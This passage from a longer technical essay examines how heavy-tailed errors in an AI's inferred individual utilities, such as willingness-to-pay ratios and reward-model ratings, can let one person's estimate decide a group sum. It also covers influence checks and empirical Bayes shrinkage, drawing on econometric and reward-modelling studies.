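An *uncertainty head* is an extra output that estimates how much a score might vary. Zhang and colleagues used every annotator's judgment to train reward models that predict a distribution of scores, whose width reflects disagreement between people. These models were much better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, improving AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.16. An AI could use this to notice that quiet hours are controversial. But it would learn little about whether it has misread Ana, because a head trained on the answers she gives from strict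 habit would estimate low uncertainty.

Researchers have begun to test whether the stated uncertainties are accurate. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared five methods on simulated control tasks and found that PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC had the lowest calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several designs that output an upper and a lower bound for each preference probability, and penalises a lower bound that is too high or an upper bound that is too low. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly on this measure, so it is useful only alongside a measure of how narrow the bounds are.

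Even perfect bounds of this kind would only limit the probability that Ana chooses quiet, and the AI can't work out her gap from that probability unless it also knows her β. If the AI cautiously subtracts twice the typical spread (about 0.15) from the five networks' average of +3, it still estimates her gap at +2.7, so the house goes quiet at ten.

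## Heavy-tailed errors and how one person's estimate decides the sum

A wrong β, a strict habit, a short unanimous record or an overfitted network can each make the AI's estimate of one person's utility far too large. Whether this changes the decision depends on how everyone's errors combine. Moderate, independent errors largely cancel when the AI adds many people's utilities. *Heavy-tailed* errors, which are very large much more often than normally distributed errors, cancel slowly or not at all.

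Statisticians often describe such a tail by an exponent α, where the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x^(−α) for large x. Raising x tenfold makes such an error a thousand times rarer if α = 3, but only ten times rarer if α = 1.

### Dividing by an estimated unit

Suppose the housemates' common unit is money, and one unit of utility is worth €10 a month off the rent. Ana's true gap of +1 then means that quiet is worth €10 a month to her. The AI measures how strongly the log-odds of her choices respond to quiet and how strongly they respond to €10, and divides:

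inferred gap = response to quiet / response to €10

Economists call this ratio *willingness to pay*. It is useful here because Ana's β appears in both responses and cancels, so the AI no longer mistakes a careful Ana for a desperate one. But the AI now has to divide by an estimated number that may be close to zero.

Suppose both responses are truly 1. The AI knows the response to quiet exactly but has only about twenty answers about money, so its estimate of the response to €10 has a roughly normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The inferred gap then has a 14 percent chance of exceeding +2, which is enough to overturn the house's decision. It has a 1.3 percent chance of exceeding +10 and a 0.11 percent chance of exceeding +100. Beyond that, the gap is a tenth as likely to exceed a threshold ten times higher, so α is 1. In another 2.3 percent of cases, the estimated response to money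 is negative, and the AI concludes that Ana prefers the open room.

This distribution has no mean. A mean is the sum of each possible estimate multiplied by its probability. Estimates between 100 and 1,000 contribute about 0.25 to that sum, and every later tenfold range contributes about 0.25 more, so the positive estimates add up to infinity. The negative estimates add up to minus infinity in the same way, and infinity minus infinity is undefined. Making the response to quiet uncertain as well doesn't produce a mean, so a ratio of two normal estimates generally has none. The distribution in this example does have a median, which is 0.97.

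The same problem arises with units other than money. Hess (2026) points out in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that any attribute can serve as the common unit, including time. If the housemates defined the unit as the difference between a heated and an unheated bathroom, the AI would have to divide by each person's response to the heating. Someone who hardly notices the cold would get enormous gaps on every other question.

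Measuring preferences in money also favours the rich, even when the AI makes no errors, because people with higher incomes tend to respond less to €10. In one of the models Hess discusses, income changes a person's willingness to pay for everything in the same proportion. If the income elasticity is 0.5, a housemate with four times the average income gets twice the weight on every rule.

### Exploding prices in real and simulated surveys

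The same problem arises in research on travel choices, where analysts often let cost sensitivity vary from person to person according to a distribution they pick, and then divide by cost sensitivity to calculate willingness to pay. Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, give a test for whether the average willingness to pay exists. Let f(θ) be the density of cost sensitivity θ. The k-th moment of 1/θ (the first is the mean, and the variance also requires the second) exists if f(θ)/θ^h approaches a finite limit as θ approaches zero for some h greater than k − 1.

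Whether 1/θ has a mean or a variance depends on how quickly people become rare as their cost sensitivity θ approaches zero. If the density of θ is still positive at zero, as with a normal distribution, 1/θ has no mean. If the density falls linearly to zero, 1/θ has a mean but no variance. More generally, if the density behaves like θ^h near zero, 1/θ has tail exponent α = h + 1.

Daly and colleagues illustrated this by simulating how much travellers would pay to save an hour. They fixed the sensitivity to time, drew ten million values of cost sensitivity, and then repeated the simulation ten times.

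| Distribution of cost sensitivity | Median value of an hour | Average of the ten simulated means | Standard deviation of those means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | £6.00 | £60.23 | £13.92 |
| Triangular from 0 to 1 | £6.00 | £8.32 | £0.01 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.3 | £5.60 | £1.88 | £6.57 |

Only the triangular distribution has a true mean, and its simulated mean is the only stable one. The other simulated means depend on a handful of extreme draws, even with ten million draws per run. An analyst who ran the normal case once could easily get a plausible number and not suspect a problem.

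In the normal case, trimming the most extreme 1 percent of the draws stabilised the mean at £7.24, and trimming 10 percent hardly changed it. But the variance fell from 1,955 to 171, so it depended on how much the analyst chose to trim. Daly and colleagues conclude that the analyst should change the model instead. This is right if the extreme values describe real travellers, but if they come from errors, the infinite mean is itself an artefact and the trimmed mean may be closer to what people want.

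In *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, Carson and Czajkowski (2019) simulated the ratio of two normal estimates, each with a true value of 1 and just significant at the 5 percent level. The standard deviation of the ratios was 0.82 with 100 draws, 303 with a million and 12,770 with 100 million, while the median stayed at 0.97 from 1,000 draws upward. Many published studies use between 100 and 10,000 draws. To ensure that the mean exists, Carson and Czajkowski propose writing cost sensitivity as the exponential of another number, so it can't reach zero or change sign.

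Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, call this proposal ill-conceived. Estimates from real data are only *asymptotically* normal, meaning their distribution approaches a normal one as the data grow, and this implies nothing about their far tails. The ratio of two maximum-likelihood estimates is itself a maximum-likelihood estimate, so it also becomes normal in large samples. The ratio has no mean when cost sensitivities across a population really are normally distributed, and they object to applying that result to estimation error. They add that the exponential form changes the estimated cost sensitivity only when its sign is wrong, and that it then hides a useful warning about the data by pushing the estimate toward zero.

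Their argument holds for a survey with thousands of answers, but a single housemate gives far fewer. Suppose the AI asks Ana four times whether she would prefer an otherwise identical house that costs €10 less, and her answers are independent. There is a 23 percent chance that she picks each option twice, which makes her estimated response to money exactly zero and the estimated value of quiet infinite. There is a 29 percent chance that she picks the cheaper house every time, which makes her estimated response to money infinite, so quiet seems to be worth nothing to her. These estimates don't follow a normal curve, but they still show the danger that Carson and Czajkowski warn about.

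### Exponentials and mixtures

Writing the unit as an exponential keeps it positive but creates a different kind of long tail. An error of +2 in the logarithm multiplies the unit by 7.4, and an error of +4 by 55. The same happens when an AI estimates the logarithm of each person's β, a common way to keep β positive.

If errors in the logarithm are normal, the errors in the estimate are *lognormal*. Their mean and variance are finite, but these can be of little practical use. For example, if everyone has the same true gap and the errors in the logarithm have a standard deviation of 2, the 1 percent of people with the most inflated estimates account for 37 percent of the inferred total. If large errors in the logarithm are more common than under a normal distribution, and their probability falls only exponentially with size, the errors in the estimate follow a power law with a finite α.

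Crastes dit Sourd (2023), in *A new empirical approach for mitigating exploding implicit prices*, compared 12 models on each of four datasets from real surveys, about coffee machines, flood protection, a Polish forest and chicken meat. A model with lognormal price sensitivity fit best overall in all four, but its average willingness to pay was often far above that of a benchmark model that estimated willingness to pay directly. The largest gap was for flood defences in France, where the average was 1,311 percent above the benchmark, or about 14 times as high.

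His alternative sets a positive floor on each person's price sensitivity, tied to the typical value. The resulting averages differed from the benchmark by a mean of 7.49 percent, with large differences between datasets. He calls the loss of fit marginal. On the coffee data, the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, rose only from 3,061.4 to 3,063.4. But on the forest data it rose by 28, which by the usual rules of thumb is strong evidence for the lognormal. Still, models that predict choices about equally well can give very different averages, because the average depends on people who hardly react to price, and the choices contain little information about exactly how insensitive they are.

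Estimating willingness to pay directly doesn't create the missing information. Hess shows that the direct model and the ratio model are often the same model written in different coordinates. They diverge when the analyst assumes that people's coefficients are independent of one another, because this assumption means different things in the two forms:

- In the ratio form, it implies that people who care less about cost are willing to pay more for everything. The right tail is typically much longer.
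- In the direct form, it implies that people who care more about cost also care more about everything else.

The two forms become identical when the coefficients are lognormal and their correlations are unrestricted. An independence assumption that the analyst never meant to make can therefore determine how long the tail is, and so how much influence the most extreme person has.

Heavy tails can also arise without any division or exponential, because some people answer carefully and at length while others tap through a few questions. Suppose errors are normal for everyone, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 95 percent of people and 5 for the rest. The standard deviation for the whole group is 1.2, and 1.6 percent of people have errors more than four times that large, about 260 times as many as under a single normal distribution. This mixture still has a finite variance. If the spread varies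 continuously and can be arbitrarily large for some people, the mixture can have a power-law tail.

### When one error outweighs the margin

An inferred sum is the true sum plus everyone's errors. When the AI compares two options, it picks the wrong one if the errors favour that option by more than the true margin. In the house, if only Ana's estimate is wrong, her error has to exceed +1. If the others' errors already favour A by 0.6, hers only has to exceed 0.4.

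A larger group usually has a larger total margin, which offers some protection. Suppose a town of 1,000 people faces the same choice as the house, with the same margin of 0.2 per person. The total margin is 200, so a single error has to exceed 200 to decide the choice alone. With normal errors of ordinary size, this almost never happens. With heavy-tailed errors, it depends on whether the probability that one person's error exceeds the total margin falls faster than the number of people grows.

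Among n people, the largest error is typically about the size that one error in n exceeds, which is proportional to n^(1/α). When α is between 1 and 2, the sum of all the errors is about as large as the largest one, so the error of the average shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), rather than n^(−1/2) as it would if the errors had finite variance.

The table below assumes that errors are independent and favour neither option on average. Where no average exists, it assumes they are symmetric. In the last column, 10 percent of people have an error of more than 1 in favour of the wrong option, and larger errors become rarer at a rate set by α.

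| Tail of the errors | Error of the average, n people | With 1,000 people | Chance that one person's error alone exceeds the margin of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | n^(−1/2) | 32 times smaller | practically 0 |
| α = 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 10 times smaller | 3.5% |
| α = 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 3 times smaller | 16% |
| α = 1 | constant | no smaller | 39% |
| α = 0.8 | n^(1/4) | 6 times larger | 76% |

In the house, each of the five people has a 10 percent chance of an error above the margin of 1, so the chance of at least one such error is 41 percent in every row. Moving from the house to the town removes the danger if the errors are normal, but barely reduces it if α is 1.

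The *Cauchy distribution*, which describes the ratio of two independent normal numbers with mean zero, has α = 1 exactly. The average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error. If half of all errors are larger than 0.2 in either direction, the AI picks the wrong rule 25 percent of the time, whether there are five people or five million. Errors that are always positive are worse. In the uniform example of Daly and colleagues, the typical simulated mean rises by about £7 with every tenfold increase in the number of draws.

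Even when the errors have finite variance, the average can be imprecise. With lognormal multipliers whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 1,000 people still has a standard deviation equal to 23 percent of its mean. The standard deviation does shrink as n^(−1/2), but for one person it is about 7.3 times the mean.

When a sum of heavy-tailed errors is unusually large, one error usually accounts for most of it. Suppose two people's errors add up to 20. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, they are most likely to be about 10 each, since two errors of 10 are far more probable than one near 20 and one near 0. If they follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, the combination of 19 and 1 is about 64 times as probable as 10 and 10. So when heavy-tailed errors lead the AI to choose the wrong option, the cause is often the error in one person's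 estimate.

If the AI kept every estimate within the range from 0 to 1 that Fickinger and colleagues assume, one person's estimate could change an option's average by at most 1/N in a group of N people, however wrong the estimate was. Like capping, this would suppress large real differences in intensity.

### More options, more errors to choose from

When the AI chooses between only two rules, an inflated estimate has a fair chance of favouring the better one and doing no harm. That chance is smaller when the AI searches many options for the highest total.

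Suppose that one in a hundred of the AI's utility estimates is 4 too high and the rest are right. With two rules and five housemates, the AI makes ten estimates, and the chance that at least one is inflated is 10 percent. With thirty rules it makes 150 estimates, and the chance is 78 percent. The inflated estimate will then almost always be for a rule other than the best one, and the AI will choose that rule unless the best rule's true sum is more than 4 higher.

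Picking the rule with the highest inferred total usually means picking one whose total is overestimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. If ten rules are equally good and their inferred totals have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's total is too high by 1.5 on average. With a thousand such rules, it is too high by 3.2 on average.

Heavy tails make the search much more dangerous. Going from ten options to a thousand roughly doubles the largest error if the errors are normal, but multiplies it by about 22 if α is 1.5. An AI that can invent new house rules, rather than choose from a short list, has almost unlimited chances to find one that a single housemate seems to adore. More computing power for the search then leads to worse choices unless the estimates also improve.

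### Whose estimate is the extreme one

The people most likely to dominate the sum are those who choose very consistently, follow strict rules or have answered only a few questions. People with unusual tastes are also at risk if a network fills in their missing answers, because it was trained on few people like them. When the AI divides by a common unit, the most likely people are those whose choices hardly respond to that unit, including anyone who ignored the price in the questionnaire.

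Differences in how people use a rating scale also matter more when each option has few raters. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues note in *Robust Sparse Voting* (2024) that the outcome of a scientific paper's peer review may depend more on whether its reviewers habitually give strong or mild verdicts than on the paper's quality.

Allouah and colleagues prove that when people rate only some of the options, neither the average nor the median limits how much one person can change an option's score. If Ana is the only housemate who has rated a heating rule, its average and median are both her score. A median protects a group against one extreme estimate only if enough other people have rated the same option.

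An extreme negative estimate can also decide the outcome. If the AI infers that Ana values one of thirty rules at −50, the house will never adopt that rule, so the error works as a veto. This error is harder to notice than an extreme positive one, because nobody sees the rule that the AI rejected.

Dividing by a tiny unit inflates all of a person's gaps, so it has an even broader effect. The house then follows Ana's ranking of the rules, and the other four people matter only where she is indifferent. If the estimate of her unit falls slightly below zero, the AI reverses her ranking, so the house gets the rule she likes least and she appears to be the one who wanted it.

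People whom the AI reads as indifferent lose influence without anyone noticing. Suppose Ben has little money and responds three times as strongly to €10 as Ana does. If the AI measures preferences in money, it estimates his preference for the open room at a third of what it would be if he responded to money as she does. None of the estimates in the house looks alarming, and the inferred total may be ordinary, but Ben's preference counts for less in every decision.

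### Checking who decided

An AI that keeps each person's estimate separate can test whether one of them is deciding the outcome. The simplest measure is the largest person's share of the total, computed from the sizes of the gaps without their signs:

share = size of that person's gap / sum of the sizes of all gaps

If the gaps kept their signs, large gaps in opposite directions could cancel and leave a total near zero, which would make the shares meaningless. With the true gaps in the house, Ana's share is 1/3, or 33 percent. If the AI wrongly infers +3 for her, her share is 3/5, or 60 percent.

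In a large group, the largest error's share of the total also indicates how heavy the tail is. Under a normal distribution, the largest of 1,000 errors makes up about 0.4 percent of their total size. At α = 1.5, it typically makes up 3 or 4 percent. If α is below 1, the share doesn't fall toward zero as the group grows. A share that stays high as people are added therefore suggests that adding more won't help.

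The other test is to leave out each person in turn and see whether the choice changes. This is how it works out when the AI has inferred +3 for Ana:

| Left out | Inferred sum of the rest | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +1 | A |
| Ana | −2 | B |
| Any one of the others | +1.5 | A |

With the correct estimate of +1, the sum is −1 for the whole group, −2 without Ana and −0.5 without any one of the others, so B wins in every case. Allouah and colleagues use the same comparison, with and without one person, to define a limit on each person's influence that a voting rule can guarantee in advance.

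Neither test can show that an estimate is wrong. If Ana has the early shift and a true gap of +3, her share is also 60 percent and leaving her out also changes the choice, yet A is the right rule. A close decision can also fail the second test when every estimate is correct. If a vote passes by one ballot, leaving out any voter on the winning side changes the result. The AI can use the tests to find whose estimate to examine and how large an error would change the decision. Here the decision changes if Ana's true gap is below +2, so an error of one third in her β is enough.

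Leaving out one person at a time can miss the problem when two estimates are extreme. Suppose a house has ten members, and the AI infers +5 for both Ana and another careful early riser, whose true gaps are +1, while the other eight are at −0.5. The true sum is −2, but the inferred sum is +6. Leaving out either of the two still gives +1, so the AI still chooses A. The choice changes only when both are left out. The AI can check every pair in a house, but the number of combinations grows quickly in a town. There, it is more practical to remove the largest estimates one after another and count how many must be removed before the choice changes.

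An AI that divides by a common unit should also check how precisely it has estimated that unit. Carson and Czajkowski report that the statistician D. J. Finney considered the standard formula for the error of a ratio adequate only when the denominator is more than 8.75 times its own standard error. If Ana's response to €10 is 1, she would have to give about 390 independent answers about money alone to reach that level. Asking about larger sums reduces this to about 175, still far more than most housemates would be willing to give.

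## Shrinking individual estimates toward the population

Someone who knew only about five quiet evenings probably wouldn't conclude that Ana cares more about noise than her four housemates put together. They would also consider how strongly people usually feel about noise. *Shrinkage* formalizes this caution by moving an uncertain individual estimate toward a population value. The less certain the estimate is, the further it moves.

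### How much of an estimate to keep

Suppose people's true gaps vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and the AI's estimate of one person's gap has an error with mean zero and variance V. The AI mixes the two sources, putting weight w on the person's own estimate and 1 − w on μ. Averaged over the population, the squared error of the mixture is

w²V + (1 − w)²τ²

The part w²V is noise from the person's own answers, and (1 − w)²τ² is the cost of treating people as more typical than they are. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

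w = τ² / (τ² + V)

The expected squared error is then w × V, which is always less than V, the expected squared error of the unshrunk estimate. μ and τ² are rarely known in advance, but an AI can estimate them from everyone's data together, which statisticians call *empirical Bayes*.

In the case where Ana's true gap is +1, she gave five quiet answers out of five. The AI adds half an answer to each count and infers a gap of +2.40. The corresponding V is the sum of the reciprocals of the corrected counts, 1/5.5 + 1/0.5 = 2.18. The other four have each given about 85 answers, so their V is 0.05, and their estimates happen to be exactly right. τ² is 0.36, the variance of the true gaps in the house. To get μ, the AI averages the five estimates with weights of 1/(τ² + V), which gives Ana's noisy estimate little weight. The result is −0.39.

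| | Ana | Each of the others | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +1 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Inferred gap | +2.40 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Weight on own estimate | 0.14 | 0.88 | |
| Gap after shrinkage | +0.01 | −0.49 | −1.94 |

Without shrinkage, the house chooses rule A and goes quiet at ten. With shrinkage, it correctly chooses rule B and the common room stays open. But shrinkage has also removed Ana's real preference of +1 along with the error in her estimate. This does no harm here, because B is the better rule anyway. If the other four had gaps of only −0.2 each, rule A would lead by 0.2 in the true sum. The same procedure would then give a sum of −0.5 and wrongly choose B, while the unshrunk estimates would have led to A.

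The formula for V is crude when all of a person's answers agree. A *hierarchical Bayesian* model doesn't need it. The model treats each person's gap as a draw from a population distribution (the *prior*) and combines this prior directly with the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the person's answers. With a normal prior of mean −0.39 and variance 0.36, Ana's most probable gap is +0.35. The sum is then −1.6, so B still wins.

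The calculation also assumed that τ² was known. It is usually estimated by subtracting the average V from the variance of the inferred gaps. In the house this gives 1.2, more than three times the true value, because Ana's inflated estimate makes people look more different than they are. Her gap then shrinks only to +0.7 and the sum to −1.3, which still favours B. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which applies the same formula to the arms of randomised experiments, warns that the estimate of this variance is noisy when there are few arms, and the house has only five people. An AI that manages many houses could estimate τ² across all of them.

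### The cost to people who care a great deal

The method grew out of a result that James and Stein published in 1961. When estimating at least three quantities with equal normal errors, a certain kind of shrinkage gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the idea to predict baseball averages. Because the guarantee applies only to the total error, shrinkage can improve overall accuracy while making some individual estimates much worse. Efron later distinguished between overall accuracy and inferences about individuals.

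Who loses follows from the error formula. For a person whose true gap is θ, shrinkage lowers the expected squared error only if

(θ − μ)² < V + 2τ²

With five answers and μ = −0.39, this covers anyone whose true gap is below about +1.3. If Ana's gap is +1, shrinkage gives her a better estimate on average, even though it hides her preference. If she works the early shift and her gap is +3, her estimate gets worse. She then usually gives five quiet answers out of five, and when she does, the AI assigns her a gap of about zero and opens the common room under her bedroom.

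More answers would help her, but she would need to give about 136 before her shrunk estimate outweighs the other four, assuming the AI keeps μ and τ² fixed and her record matches her true choice probability exactly. Each choice reveals little when someone almost always picks the same option. At a gap of 3, one answer carries about a fifth as much information as at a gap of 0.5, so V is about five times as large for the same number of answers, and shrinkage is strongest for the people with the strongest preferences.

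The standard formula assumes that an estimate's precision is unrelated to the true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) calls this assumption theoretically questionable and often false in real data. When it fails, shrinkage can produce worse estimates and worse selections based on them. The paper's alternative lets the population mean and spread depend on precision. In a scaled-up version of a study that looks for neighbourhoods with high economic mobility, this method consistently picked better neighbourhoods than standard shrinkage. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) builds on the same model. In a shared house, people with early shifts may have little time to answer questions, so those with the noisiest estimates may also care most. An AI that had learned this from other houses would shrink their estimates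 toward a higher mean.

Designers might prefer a guarantee that shrinkage never raises total error, whatever the true gaps are. When variances are unequal, that guarantee brings what Morris (2012) describes as a "reversed shrinkage defect", in which the noisiest estimates shrink less than the precise ones. An AI with this defect would shrink Ana's estimate, which is based on five answers, less than anyone else's, which is based on 85.

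### When shrinkage doesn't change the sum

Shrinkage can improve every individual estimate and still leave the decision exactly as it was. Suppose the AI shrinks n people's estimates g₁, …, gₙ by the same factor toward their own average ḡ. The new sum is

Σ [w gᵢ + (1 − w) ḡ] = w Σ gᵢ + (1 − w) n ḡ = Σ gᵢ

because n times the average is the sum. If the AI moves all five unshrunk estimates halfway toward their mean of +0.08, Ana goes from +2.40 to +1.24 and the others go from −0.50 to −0.21. The sum is still +0.40, and the house still goes quiet at ten. The same holds for any number of options, even if the factor differs from one option to the next, since each option keeps its total.

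Shrinking everyone's estimates toward zero by the same factor w multiplies every option's total by w, so the ranking doesn't change. The same cancellation occurs when an AI assumes one wrong β for everybody.

This case is common. *Large-Scale Estimation under Unknown Heteroskedasticity* (2025) points out that the usual model, with normal errors and a normal population, applies the same shrinkage to all units with the same number of observations. If the AI asks each housemate five times, assumes the same V for all of them and shrinks toward the house average, it gets the wrong rule in 31 percent of houses, the same as without shrinkage.

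Shrinking toward a fixed mean from outside the house can change the winner. If the AI moves everyone halfway toward −0.2, the sum becomes half of +0.40 plus half of 5 × (−0.2), or −0.3, and B wins. The result depends only on the house's total, so it would be the same if all five people had mild gaps of +0.08. The AI has let outsiders' opinions count against the whole house without identifying Ana's estimate as the doubtful one.

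To reduce one person's undue influence on a sum, the AI has to shrink some people's estimates more than others, so it needs to know whose estimates are uncertain. Shrinking all estimates equally can change the AI's choice if it doesn't use a sum. Suppose it maximises the utility of the worst-off person, and rule 1 gives two people 0 and 10 while rule 2 gives them 2 each. The AI picks rule 2 at first. After it moves each estimate halfway to the average for that rule, rule 1 gives 2.5 and 7.5 while rule 2 still gives 2 each, so it picks rule 1.

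*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) estimates the tastes of an online wine shop's customers and subtracts a multiple of the sum of all squared parameters from the fit. This amounts to a normal prior centred on zero. The penalty is equally strong for everyone, but it moves the estimates for a customer with two purchases much further than those for a customer with two hundred, because there is less evidence to offset it. Since the penalty does not shrink all estimates by the same factor, it can change a ranking.

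### Errors that the variance leaves out

The amount of shrinkage now depends on V. The usual formula for V accounts only for sampling error from having few answers, not for error from a wrong β or a wrong choice model. In the table, μ, τ² and the other four housemates stay the same, and the source of Ana's estimate changes.

| Ana's situation | Inferred gap | V | After shrinkage | Inferred sum | True sum |
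|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap +1, five quiet answers out of five | +2.4 | 2.18 | 0.0 | −1.9 | −1 |
| True gap +1, 1,000 answers, β of 3 taken for 1 | +3.0 | 0.02 | +2.8 | +0.9 | −1 |
| True gap +1, 1,000 answers from a strict habit | +4.6 | 0.10 | +3.5 | +1.6 | −1 |
| True gap +3, five quiet answers out of five | +2.4 | 2.18 | 0.0 | −1.9 | +1 |
| True gap +3, 1,000 answers | +3.0 | 0.02 | +2.8 | +0.9 | +1 |

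Shrinkage leads to the right rule in the first and last rows. In the two rows where the AI's model of how Ana chooses is wrong, shrinkage barely changes the estimate, because a thousand answers make the error variance look tiny.

One repair is to include uncertainty about the model in V. If the AI's β for a person is typically off by half, an inferred gap of +3 has an extra error of about 1.5, and V rises to about 2.3. Ana's +3 then shrinks to +0.1, and the common room stays open. The repair works for careful Ana, but it shrinks the estimate just as much for the Ana who works the early shift and has given 1,000 answers, because her record looks identical. The designer also has to know roughly how wrong β tends to be.

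### Discounting an estimate because it is extreme

With normal errors, the AI keeps the same fraction of an estimate's distance from μ however large that distance is. An absurd estimate of +10 thus gets the same weight as a plausible +1 with the same V. The result can also be far from both the person's estimate and the population mean. If V equals τ², an estimate of +3 and a population mean of −0.39 combine to give +1.3, which is 2.8 standard deviations from both. *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* (2016) describes this as a general fault of light-tailed errors, which can lead to conclusions that no source of information supports.

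Under a heavy-tailed error model, an estimate far from the population is more likely to come from a large error than from a very unusual person. A.P. Dawid worked out the theory in 1973. As *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) recounts, he showed how an extreme observation can automatically lose its influence on the conclusion.

The next table gives Ana's most probable gap when the AI reports an error of about 0.15. The heavy-tailed column uses a Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a tail exponent α of 2.

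| Inferred gap | With normal errors | With heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.92 | +0.94 |
| +3 | +2.80 | −0.03 |
| +10 | +9.39 | −0.28 |

An ordinary estimate barely changes under either model. With heavy-tailed errors, however, the +3 estimate shrinks to about zero, and the +10 estimate has even less effect than the +3. The AI can therefore reject estimates produced by a wrong β or a strict habit without knowing which was the cause.

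This protection works because the population has lighter tails than the errors. The proof for regression models in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) relies on a prior that falls off exponentially. A designer could just as well give the population heavy tails and the errors light ones. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) studies this arrangement, in which extreme values incur a smaller penalty, so Ana's +3 would stay at about +3.

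Both versions fit Ana's record, so the designer in effect has to judge whether people with a gap of +3 are rarer than inference errors of that size. If the AI assumes heavy-tailed errors and Ana really has the early shift, it ignores her preference because it is so strong, and a weaker preference would have more influence.

### Shrinkage applied to people who rate chatbots

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper from June, tests the weight τ²/(τ² + V) on PRISM's 0-to-100 ratings of chatbot replies. One reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, scores every reply for everyone. For each rater, Raj then fits a line:

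rating = slope × model score + offset

The slope is the number of points a person's rating rises for each unit of the model's score, and the offset measures how generous that person is in general. With few ratings, the fitted lines are unreliable, so the method shrinks each slope and offset toward its population average. This does not require retraining the reward model.

Raj fitted lines for 1,394 people with between 6 and 144 ratings each, and measured the typical error (the root mean squared error) on ratings held back from the fit:

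| Method | Typical error in rating points | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines, shrunk | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from giving each person their own line. Shrinkage adds about 1.5 points, though it matters more when ratings are scarce. Without shrinkage, individual lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared line. Shrunk lines were better than the shared line from five ratings onward, but worse with three. The overall gain fell to 7.55 percent when Raj predicted later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88 percent when he held back a whole conversation at a time. On PluriHarms, the gain was 9.66 percent.

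In simulations modelled on PRISM, having to estimate τ² raised the error only slightly, by about 0.2 percent with 1,394 raters and about 4 percent with 100. These simulations provide little evidence about how large the error would be for a household of five.

The method failed badly in one set of tests on the HelpSteer2 dataset. The dataset's ratings don't identify the raters, so Raj treated five qualities of a response, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five people. When he trained the reward model on coherence, shrinkage cut the error by 42 percent with Phi-3-medium-14B but raised it by 171 percent with Llama-3-8B and 110 percent with Yi-1.5-34B. The result for Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. The scores of the two failing models bunched together, which may be the cause, but Raj offers this only as an observation. When he trained the same models on verbosity instead, shrinkage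 improved predictions of coherence for all four. The failures therefore depend on both the base model and the training, so a developer can't assume that the PRISM result will carry over.

For an AI that adds up utilities, the most revealing result is what happened when Raj used only half of the method. Shrinking offsets alone gave a gain of 7.46 percent, and shrinking slopes alone gave 0.74 percent. But offsets, like any constant added to one person's utilities, cancel when the AI compares options. Only the slope affects a person's weight in the sum, and it contributed about one percentage point on top of the offsets. (The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the model's scores, so that they carried no information about the replies.)

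There is a further limit. All the lines start from the same model score, so everyone with a positive slope ranks the replies identically. Adding up their predicted ratings gives

(sum of slopes) × model score + (sum of offsets)

and as long as the slopes add up to a positive number, this ranks the replies just as the reward model did before any correction. Raj proves the corresponding result for individuals, and the share of pairs ranked correctly was indeed 68.34 percent with and without shrinkage. So *PEBS* is good evidence that shrinkage makes predicted ratings more accurate. It can't show whether shrinkage stops one person from deciding a sum, because in this model nobody disagrees about what is best.

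By Raj's count, the method helped 71.9 percent of raters and hurt 28.1 percent. It shrinks estimates most for raters with few ratings, so if those raters come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, it understates how those groups' preferences differ from the population's. Raj recommends auditing minority raters wherever rare but real extremes matter to the decision.

### Evidence from yogurt and cameras

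Marketing researchers have used hierarchical models for decades to estimate the tastes of people who make few choices, in settings where people disagree about the options. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, compared methods on 98 shoppers' repeated purchases from four yogurt brands, holding back each shopper's last three purchases for testing. A model that assumed everyone had the same tastes predicted 47.6 percent of these correctly, and a hierarchical model that assumed normally distributed tastes predicted 74.5 percent. The hierarchical model's accuracy rose from 62 percent for shoppers with 5 to 10 purchases to 95 percent for those with more than 40.

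A pretrained network called TabPFN did slightly better overall, at 77.2 percent. Its advantage was largest for shoppers with 11 to 40 purchases, and Liu and Zhang suggest that assuming a normal population distorts the estimates of atypical people in this range. That would be direct evidence that shrinkage harms people like Ana, but it is thin. Five of the 98 shoppers account for about 91 percent of the difference in log-likelihood, as one would expect if shrinkage hurts a few unusual people, but Liu and Zhang don't show that these five had unusual tastes. Two hierarchical models with more flexible populations, which should have fit atypical shoppers better, did slightly worse than the normal one.

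A study of camera choices compares shrinkage with individual estimates more directly. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, used a survey in which each person made 16 choices among digital cameras, with the option of buying none. They inferred each person's tastes from up to 12 choices and predicted the last four in three ways:

- An individual fit used only that person's choices, with a very weak penalty on large values.
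- A fixed prior assumed a broad normal population that the researchers had chosen in advance.
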